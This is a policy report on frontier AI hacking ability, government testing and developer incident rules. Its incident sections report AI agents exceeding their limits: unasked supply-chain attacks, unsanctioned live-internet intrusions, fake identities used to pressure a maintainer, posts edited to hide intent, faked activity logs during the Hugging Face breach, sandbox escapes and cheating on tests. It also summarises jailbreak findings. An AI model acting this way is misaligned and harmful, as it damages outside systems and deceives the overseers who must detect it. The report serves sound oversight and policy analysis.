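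CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the US models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the US models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. R1-0528 was already available as an open-weight model, so the test did not delay its release, but no fix could reach every copy. In July 2026 CAISI and AISI jointly tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and AISI reported that it trailed the leading closed US models in cyber capability.

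Developers run similar tests and hire private firms to run more, so government testing has to add something to these to justify the wait. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, points to continuity as a benefit, because UK AISI has run the same cyber tests since 2023 and can compare different companies' models on equal terms. Developers tend to change their tests as models outgrow them. OpenAI, for instance, replaced its older cyber tests when it assessed GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026.

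### How well models attack a network

UK AISI's simplest cyber tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a small target and retrieve hidden data. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time. Each task isolates one or two skills, so the institute also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full attack on it has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

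UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published the following month, reports results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. This version finished 6 of 10 attempts and also solved a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the higher score could be due to chance. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, the newer one would lead by at least this much about 18 per cent of the time. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of improvement, because no model had solved that network before.

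Neither network had anyone defending it. The simulations also lacked common security tools and didn't penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it a way in. That description may fit a rural hospital better than a bank, so the result is most relevant to the defenders least likely to be early partners.

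The two versions also show a problem with any review that has a fixed date. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that Project Glasswing's partners received the stronger version, while some testers had scored the weaker one. UK AISI tested the weaker version before release, so its April figures understated what the partners' model could do. If a developer keeps training during a 30-day review, the findings may be out of date by the end. If officials make the developer stop, it loses the improvements it would have made during the review, in addition to the 30 days of waiting.

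Models are also becoming too capable for the tests to measure. UK AISI estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with 80 per cent reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, but AISI could not say by how much. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. In July AISI reported finding models cheating in all its cyber capability tests, which makes a high score harder to interpret.

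Even so, such results can lengthen the adaptation buffer that Toner describes without a hold on release. Alongside its April results, UK AISI advised organisations to install updates, control access and keep proper logs. If an operator follows that advice before the model spreads, s rises while x stays at zero.

### Whether an agent keeps to its task

A supply-chain attack hides malicious code in software that other people install. When UK AISI gave Astra simulated cyber tasks in 2026, the model completed such an attack on targets outside the task, without being asked, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The institute had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, and no real system was at risk.

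The two models ranked in the opposite order in OpenAI's own test. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI reported that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. The tests differed, so both results can be accurate. But a customer who saw only OpenAI's figures would have concluded that the problem was solved, which the outside test gave good reason to doubt.

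It is unclear how far the British figure applies to real networks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the result would be much weaker evidence if Astra attacks only when it correctly recognizes that its targets are simulated. The card also says that other companies' models have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their limits, and that UK AISI is running further experiments on this. In a separate test, the institute found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research unprompted.

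UK AISI also examined whether people could detect misbehaviour by reading Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Astra followed instructions about the form of this reasoning in 93 per cent of samples, compared with 48 per cent for Sol. Without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes, while Sol could solve only those that take under four minutes. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. These abilities give a model more scope to hide what it is doing, but the institute did not test whether Astra evades monitors.

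### From a finding to a repair

These results protect people only if someone changes the model, its safeguards or the systems it might attack. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September and published the system card containing the British findings the same day. The card describes new monitoring of Astra's public use, but OpenAI attributes that to its experience of running the model internally. The card informed the public of the supply-chain result, but the result did not visibly change the release.

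Developers have credited government testers with repairs in at least three cases since the start of 2025, all disclosed that September. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes two of them. In the first, CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a way of misleading the model could have taken control of the agent's session and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI's demonstration worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. In the second, UK AISI sent more than a dozen reports on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, which led OpenAI to change its product settings and retrain classifiers.

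The third case is in Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Government testers found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many forbidden requests. It disguised harmful exchanges so that Anthropic's classifiers missed them. Anthropic redesigned the structure of its safeguards instead of blocking that one method.

There are probably more than three such cases, since testers work under confidentiality agreements and a developer may prefer to fix a weakness quietly. The companies also chose which cases to publish, and each had an interest in making the relationship look productive. Within those limits, the cases are better evidence for testing than for delaying release. CAISI found the ChatGPT Agent flaws by attacking the product after its release, though early access had helped it learn how the system worked. The other two repairs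 came from repeated contact over months, which a single 30-day inspection would not provide.

Officials have also changed releases, such as the release of GPT-5.6 and the release of Fable 5, whose safeguards CAISI had tested. But in those cases they restricted access, which is different from a developer fixing a weakness that a tester reported.

A repair of this kind delays attackers for an uncertain length of time. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. OpenAI says that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type, and that it aims to make them slow and expensive to find. Four private firms looked for serious ones in Astra and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. A government team's safeguard tests would delay attackers further only if the team found jailbreaks that those firms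 missed.

### The case against waiting

The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, opposes the American review outright. It argues that a federal clearance step before deployment slows a capability that is as valuable to defenders as to attackers. It would rather have developers give models directly to the people who run networks and maintain software, who have their own reasons to repair those systems. It also doubts that federal agencies pass on security information well. Participation in an existing federal scheme for sharing signs of attack fell by 65 per cent from its 2020 peak, leaving 18 federal and 87 other participants in 2024.

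Those figures are a reason to worry about what happens after a test, when somebody has to get the findings to the right people in a usable form. They are weak evidence about whether agencies can test a model. Project Glasswing, the group's main example of success, also supports its argument less well than the group suggests. UK AISI had Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced it, and Anthropic still gave the model to its partners. British officials could test the model but could not delay its release to them, so the example counts against a compulsory pause more than against government testing.

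Amy Robertson, an engineer at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, doubts that a month is enough to prepare defenders. "Thirty days may be enough to identify some of the worst problems," she said in Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* (2026), but defenders also need confirmed findings and an order of priority, and they have to coordinate patches across many suppliers. At the same event, Vaibhav Garg of the internet provider Comcast said that many organisations cannot do this work even when they have a model.

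Officials therefore cannot expect a 30-day hold to end with the worst flaws repaired. The wait does the most harm to defenders who could have started repairs on the first day, such as large software companies, whose patches millions of people depend on. Officials could reduce that harm by sending each serious finding to the software's maker as soon as they confirm it. A maker that learns of a flaw on the tenth day of a hold can start repairs 20 days before it gets the model.

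Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told the same audience that China was three to six months behind, a slightly shorter lag than UK AISI's estimate. If he is right, nearly all of a hold's value against the strongest attackers has to come from earlier repairs. Foreign developers may also stay outside the scheme. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that submitting a model to an American signals-intelligence agency could raise national security concerns in a developer's home country. If foreign developers stayed out, the review would delay American models but not their foreign rivals.

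### Has a review delayed a release?

Measuring the delay would require four dates: when the developer was otherwise ready to release the model, when officials received it, when they finished their review and when the first outside users got it. A review delays release only by the number of days it continues after the developer is otherwise ready. For example, a month-long review adds no delay if it takes place during the same month as the developer's own preparations.

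Astra shows how hard it is to judge from outside whether government testing delays a release. The White House says it finished its framework on 1 August, and OpenAI began the release 33 days later, long enough for a full 30-day review. But during August OpenAI was also isolating its research systems, encrypting copies of the model and pausing work that did not meet its new controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* presents the staged release and the limits on cyber features as the company's own decisions. These dates therefore cannot show whether the review caused any delay. CNBC's report on GPT-5.6 comes closer to evidence of a downside, but its anonymous sources described a request to limit who got the model, not a test that overran.

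The claim that review is already slowing defenders thus rests mostly on inference from the rules, which is a reason to publish the dates. Publishing them would not reveal what the testers found. Even without those dates, we can't assume the delay is zero, because a developer that expects a review may hand over its model early or postpone an announcement without telling anyone.

### When the test is the hazard

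Some government tests have put outsiders at risk. On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed data leaving a research system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute had been comparing two simulated networks using 122 runs across seven models. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that in 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

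In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the change. In another case, an agent left messages inviting other agents to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. UK AISI has found no lasting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases it was narrowly avoided and that this depended on an alert human.

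UK AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, so they did not break out of a sealed environment. It had also disabled the classifiers. It did not tell the agents how they could and could not use the connection, as OpenAI also pointed out. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that he was surprised that the network had no restrictions at all, and that with the classifiers off as well, attacks on real targets were to be expected. The institute largely accepts this, saying it had judged open access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

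Mythos 5 acted outside its limits in 9 of its 43 runs, but that rate is a poor guide to how often it would do so elsewhere, because in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The faulty prompt does not explain all the misbehavior, since other agents misbehaved even with the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

The incident is evidence that a model can do serious harm in a government laboratory before its release. UK AISI contained the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. It has since promised tighter network controls, monitoring while a test runs, and checks that each task has a permitted solution. These measures should make testing safer, but they take staff time, and restricting the network makes a test less representative of what a human attacker could do with the same model.

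### Who does the testing

UK AISI had more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024, and by 2025 it reported over 100 technical staff and a budget of about 66 million pounds a year. In 2024, Congress set aside up to 10 million dollars for the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI. The NSA is far larger than either, but its staffing and budget are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how many people it has assigned to AI models. Executive Order 14409 gave American agencies this work without new money.

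The Astra tests suggest that even the better-funded institute is short of staff or testing time. It did not complete its tests of whether people could monitor Astra as an agent, the form in which the model is most likely to cause harm, and according to the system card, limited testing time reduced the depth of its analysis. The institute may have had too few staff, or OpenAI may have handed over the model too late. Hiring more people would solve only the first problem. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had just three days with Astra and considered the low rates of misbehaviour it found weak evidence, partly because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

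Good tests also take more computing power and labor as models improve. UK AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, for each attempt on its simulated networks, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit. Human experts need more hours to establish how hard longer tasks are. And the institute has to build defended networks now that the strongest models can finish undefended ones. If the testers are short of people or computing power, a review with a fixed 30-day limit will be shallower rather than late, and when the results are secret, neither the developer's customers nor the public will know.

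## Do rules on developers' own security make their systems safer?

A developer trains, tests and uses a model inside the company for months, while a government tester may have it for days or weeks. Several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during those months inside the company. Rules for this period can require a developer to protect the model's weights (the parameters that training produces), contain agents during tests, report incidents and submit to outside audits. These rules don't restrict defenders' access to models, but it is harder to establish whether they prevent harm.

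### What each duty is supposed to do

Stolen weights give a thief everything that an open-weight release would. If the theft happens before release, attackers get the capability before defenders do, which is the worst order of events in the exposure-window formula. Developers can make theft harder by limiting how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer that in about four and a half hours, but with a limit of ten gigabytes a day, the theft would take 200 days, giving security staff time to notice. The limit would also slow the developer's own researchers, who move large files for legitimate reasons.

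Containment deals with harm that the model itself causes. Like UK AISI, developers turn safeguards down for cyber tests, so they rely on an isolated environment, or sandbox, to keep the agent's attacks away from real systems. A strong enough model may find a flaw in the sandbox too, so staff also need monitoring that alerts them when an agent goes outside its limits, and a quick way to stop it.

When an agent enters someone else's system, the owner needs to hear at once, other developers need to know what kind of control failed, and a regulator needs to know how often this happens. The incident reports required by California's SB 53 mainly serve the regulator. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), and the law exempts these reports from public-records requests. Cal OES then sends the governor and legislature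 a yearly summary without names, as *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains.

An audit checks whether a company follows its published safety framework. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, but *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law gives California no systematic way to find violations, so the state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

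### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 an AI agent system carried out tens of thousands of automated actions against Hugging Face over a weekend. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion within days but did not know whose model was behind it. On 21 July OpenAI said the agents were its own and ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The agents had broken in while working on an internal cybersecurity test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found an unauthorised message board, that 700 joined the attack, and that agents faked parts of their activity logs.

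OpenAI had an earlier chance to stop the breach. CyberScoop, citing the company's technical report, reported that the behaviour behind it had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before. OpenAI called it a failure of alignment (getting a model to do what its developers intend) as much as of security. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on them. OpenAI had a written procedure by late May. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers loss of control and has sections on detecting, investigating and reporting critical safety incidents. A law that only required such a document would probably have changed little.

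California's reporting duty did not apply either. Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told a state hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists the incidents that do. Developers must report loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes such a risk as one involving 50 or more deaths, chemical or biological weapons, or more than a billion dollars of theft or damage. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to subvert safety controls, and the July breach comes closest to this category because of the faked logs. But the Act excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, and the deception must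 show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The exclusion may not apply, because OpenAI was testing hacking rather than deception, but the second condition is harder to meet. According to the California Assembly analysis, legislators had limited some categories during drafting to incidents that actually cause harm.

A wider definition would have mattered most before the attack. OpenAI named itself as the source about a week after the breach, so a 15-day deadline would not have sped up that disclosure. But OpenAI acknowledges that it detected irregular activity in May. If that activity had counted as a reportable incident, Cal OES would have received a report by mid-June, nearly four weeks before the attack. The office could not have ordered OpenAI to stop its tests, but writing the report might have made managers take the warning more seriously. A deadline would not have helped with signs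 that OpenAI failed to notice.

### The other breaches

Hugging Face was one of several cases. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited flaws on outside platforms. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta has also disclosed unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems, Mission Local reports, and Google has disclosed a breach. The table compares four cases in which the delay is at least roughly known.

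| Incident | How the news came out | Delay | Duty closest to the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems, from April | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July | At least three months for the earliest | Containing and monitoring tests |
| OpenAI's agents hijack a German website, May | Reuters reported it in September | At least three months | Telling the owner |
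| An agent enters a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, June | Australia's government received a report in September | At least two months | Telling the owner |
| OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face disclosed it, then OpenAI named itself | About a week | Containing tests and acting on alerts |

A long delay in reporting an incident can mean that the developer did not notice it or noticed and kept quiet, and the dates alone do not show which. A reporting deadline helps only in the second case, because it runs from when the developer discovers the incident. In the first case, the developer needs better monitoring.

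Even a wider version of California's reporting duty would send a report of the Medicare case to Cal OES in confidence, and would not by itself oblige the developer to tell the system's Australian owner. A duty to notify the owner would help defenders more, because an owner who knows about an intrusion can change passwords, look for anything the agent left behind and close the way in. Cal OES also accepts confidential reports from the public, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, but a victim has to know about the intrusion to file one.

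Europe's rules set a stricter reporting deadline. The EU code of practice gives the developers that signed it five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. But all four of these breaches came before the European Commission's enforcement powers began in August, so they provide little evidence of whether those powers deter anyone.

### What outside investigators could examine

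Much of what the public knows about how OpenAI's agents cooperated comes from a review that no law required. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days working at OpenAI's offices for the review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They say that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

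OpenAI limited what the reviewers could investigate. Mission Local reports that they agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Mission Local says the review covered 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says it covered only 7 to 13 July. Neither period includes May, when OpenAI first detected something irregular. An auditor with a legal right to the company's records could ask what managers knew then and what they did about it.

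California has begun to regulate AI auditors without requiring developers to hire them. One law signed in 2026 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations and another creates a state register of AI auditors, but CalMatters notes that companies do not have to use either. The auditors promised under the White House accord are due by 31 December. American developers have therefore not yet undergone compulsory audits, so there are no results to show whether such audits work.

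How often auditors visit will matter too. SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required one audit a year. If the timing of the audit is unrelated to the problem, there is about a one-in-six chance that it will fall within a problem lasting two months. An auditor who came earlier might still have found the weak controls that let the problem develop. But to catch an agent that is already misbehaving, a developer needs continuous monitoring or outside evaluators who stay on site.

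### Would a legal duty have prevented these events?

Many politicians have treated the summer's breaches as proof that developers need binding rules. A bipartisan House caucus on AI safety, launched on 19 November with 26 founding members, cited the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents as showing that Congress needs to understand the risks and develop policy (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face hack. Nathan Calvin of the think tank Encode AI said the bill would have allowed work to start on mandatory audits and on measures against loss of control.

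They may be right, but a law can cover an event without preventing it, and nobody has shown that a legal duty would have stopped any of these breaches. OpenAI already had reasons to contain its agents and had tried to. After the breach, it paused some of its work and tightened its controls although no authority had ordered it to, which is some evidence that developers respond to danger without a law.

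However, OpenAI took those steps after the harm and under intense public attention. In May, when few people outside the company could have known of the warning signs, it carried on. A duty to act on such warnings, with compliance that outsiders were entitled to check, would give managers a reason to respond before an incident becomes public. The penalty would have to be large enough to matter. SB 53's maximum is 1 million dollars per violation, which legislators cut from 10 million while drafting the law. The law defines large developers as those with revenue above 500 million dollars a year, so a single fine is less than 0.2 per cent of such a company's annual revenue.

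Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends the present approach. It argues that the field has no agreed standards for dangerous behaviour, so the law should first collect the information lawmakers need to write better rules. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) also value SB 53 as a source of evidence, but say California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

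So far the public has learned very little through the law. Its definition excluded the Hugging Face hack, probably the most informative incident of the year. The reports developers file are confidential, and the first yearly summary is not due until 2027. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state's privacy and consumer protection committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. A short list of incidents in the first summary would therefore not show that developers had few problems.

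On 18 November, California's Government Operations Agency proposed widening incident reporting, requiring independent testing during training as well as before release, and making developers keep verified plans for shutting a model down. The state could also order a shutdown in an emergency. The duties on developers would at least apply at the stage when the Hugging Face breach began. But a shutdown order would help only if someone noticed the danger in time, and OpenAI did not connect the July attack to its own agents until after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

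### What OpenAI asks governments to require

OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, but the company now asks for binding rules. In August it urged California to strengthen SB 53, including by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It has also called for mandatory national rules on testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting, and for shared measures of progress towards self-improving AI.

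OpenAI's blueprint of 21 October, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, spreads the duties more widely. It asks governments to require developers, services that host and run models, organisations that offer AI products, and users to secure the systems they control. It also asks governments to help modernise cyber defences, strengthen public institutions and give defenders access to advanced AI. OpenAI describes the present as a limited "defender's window" before advanced hacking capabilities become widely available, an idea similar to Toner's adaptation buffer.

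Duties on users differ from duties on developers because many users are defenders. A rural hospital that must meet a new security standard may install patches sooner, which shortens its exposure. But if it has no money or staff for the work, the rule adds legal risk without improving its security. The blueprint acknowledges that maintenance is underfunded, so its requirements make most sense if the public help arrives first. Duties on hosting services could cover open-weight models running on commercial servers, but not a copy on an attacker's own machine.

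### Models that stay inside the company

Many of the rules governments have proposed or adopted start to apply when a developer releases a model. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, an analysis for the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must also address risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors". The Hugging Face breach supports his point, because OpenAI had not released one of the models involved and was running the agents with reduced safeguards in its own research environment.

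*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), from the evaluator Apollo Research, addressed this gap more than a year before the breach. It examines whether a model inside the company has the same safeguards and permissions as the version customers get, and who or what has access to it. It also covers models that companies use for their most valuable work, including AI research. A flaw in a model that helps build its successor could affect later products before any outside tester sees them.

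SB 53 partly closes the gap. Large developers must send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. Legislators removed these assessments from the law's public disclosure requirements. The behaviour that led to the Hugging Face breach developed over little more than two months, so a quarterly summary could have arrived too late even if OpenAI had recognised the danger. Under recital 97 of the EU's AI Act, the duties on general-purpose models should not apply to a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, provided that those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

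The California agency would go further and let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Any limit on internal use would have to be narrow, because developers also use their models for defence. In November OpenAI announced that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's own systems. If a cap stopped that work, the developer would lose a tool for finding flaws that could let a thief reach its weights.

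## Do access restrictions keep the capability from attackers?

A restriction on a frontier model delays attackers only if they have no quicker way to get the same capability. They can download an open-weight model, take over someone else's account, train a copy on the frontier model's answers, or jailbreak the model. A state can also build its own. The quickest route determines the attackers' date in the exposure-window formula. Governments control some of these routes far better than others.

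### Open-weight models

The strongest open-weight models of 2026 came from Chinese companies. The US government might forbid American developers to publish weights, or require American hosting services to monitor the models they run, but it cannot recall Chinese weights that people have already downloaded.

Foreign developers sometimes choose to delay releasing a model's weights. In August the Beijing company Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The government testers UK AISI and CAISI released their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*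 (2026) on 23 July, four days before that deadline. Western testers can use such delays to warn defenders, but they cannot extend them.

The safeguards on these models stop few attackers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-writing tasks with no stated malicious purpose. Anyone running their own copy can also remove the refusals.

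CAISI measured the capability of the closed US models with their classifiers switched off, but the public uses them with the classifiers on. An attacker without a jailbreak may therefore get more help from an open-weight model that scores lower.

### How far behind are they?

The estimated lag of four to seven months comes from UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and applies to the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2. The institute gave each model 70 short hacking tasks, some within reach of a data analyst and some requiring ten years' experience, then found the closed model with the nearest score and compared release dates. It did the same with simulated networks, including The Last Ones. One end of the range comes mostly from the short tasks and the other from the simulated networks. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than a closed model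 released seven months earlier that was not even among the best of its time. Through most of 2025, UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

Epoch AI's four-month estimate, published in May, covers general ability. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. That is similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch also has a separate hacking index, built from about fifteen tests that mostly measure how well a model writes exploits. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* instead measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete half the time.

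| Estimate | Open-weight model | What the tests cover | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* | GLM-5 | Length of hacking task | 5.7 |
| Epoch AI, May | Best available since January | General ability | 4 on average |
| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Several hacking tests combined | About 4 |
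| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 |

Open models' lag in general ability is a poor substitute for a measure of their lag in hacking, because the hacking lag can be shorter or longer. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability. Epoch's figures show a longer lag in hacking. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 further behind on the hacking index than the four months Epoch had measured for general ability. Estimates of the general lag also vary. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matched GLM-5.2 to a closed model only 3.4 months older, while UK AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a lag of four to eight months, using outside data.

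GLM-5.3 is the most important case because estimates disagree about whether it has caught up with Mythos Preview. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, put the model's lag in hacking at around four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Four months before the August release was April, when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners. Barry's estimate of six to seven months goes back to January or February, before anyone outside Anthropic had Mythos Preview.

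In Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12 per cent of attempts and Mythos in 14 per cent, which suggests near parity in that skill. The security firm Irregular found a wider gap on long attacks. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment whose scenarios were not identical.

An average score can also hide whether a model completes the step that matters most to an attacker. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites, and awards points for each stage of an exploit. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24, but never reached the final stage, at which an attacker can run any code they like. The strongest comparison models reached it on 20 of the 41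 flaws on average. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 also made progress on the firm's hardest problems but had no verified solutions.

By October, an open-weight model was finishing such exploits. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment in which GLM-5.3 worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published in their code but not yet sent to users. It turned these fixes into exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits need one click from the victim. Browser makers could reduce this risk by shortening the time between publishing a fix and shipping it.

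How much a lag of some months matters also depends on how fast the frontier moves and how much each attempt costs. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, as UK AISI estimated in February, a closed model with a lead of four to seven months can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. UK AISI also estimated that a full-length attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus. Extra attempts help a model that succeeds only occasionally, but not one that lacks a skill the attack needs.

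How the attacker organises the work matters too. In November the Israeli firm A Security used seven models in its own system of four cooperating agents to attack web applications with planted flaws. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws in each run, more than any of the five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The result suggests that open-weight models may be good enough to attack ordinary web applications, but it does not show that they have overtaken the frontier, because A Security sells such a system and tested no Anthropic model.

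### Stolen access, copies and jailbreaks

An attacker can also reach a restricted model through someone who has permission to use it. Sandra Joyce, who runs Google's threat intelligence group, told a House subcommittee about TeamPCP, a criminal group that claimed to have tampered with popular software projects used in AI products (Joyce, 2026, *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*). Joyce warned that this could expose many victims' API keys, the codes that let a company's software log in to an AI service. A thief with such a key gets the same access the customer had.

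Governments can prosecute people who steal access keys and require customers to protect their keys, but each new partner in a trusted access programme is another organisation that could lose one. Project Glasswing grew from 50 organisations to 200, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. If each partner independently had a 1 per cent chance of losing a key in a given month (an invented figure), the chance of at least one loss that month would be about 40 per cent with 50 partners and 87 per cent with 200. A developer that notices odd behaviour can cancel the key, so a thief may have access for only a few days.

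Distillation copies a model's abilities without needing its weights. A developer collects a strong model's answers to many questions and trains another model to produce similar ones. Meserole told the same hearing that the rise of "adversarial distillation" adds to the risk from frontier models. Keeping a model from the public cuts off the supply of answers. A government can also require developers to look for customers who collect answers in bulk, but it cannot retrieve those a rival already has.

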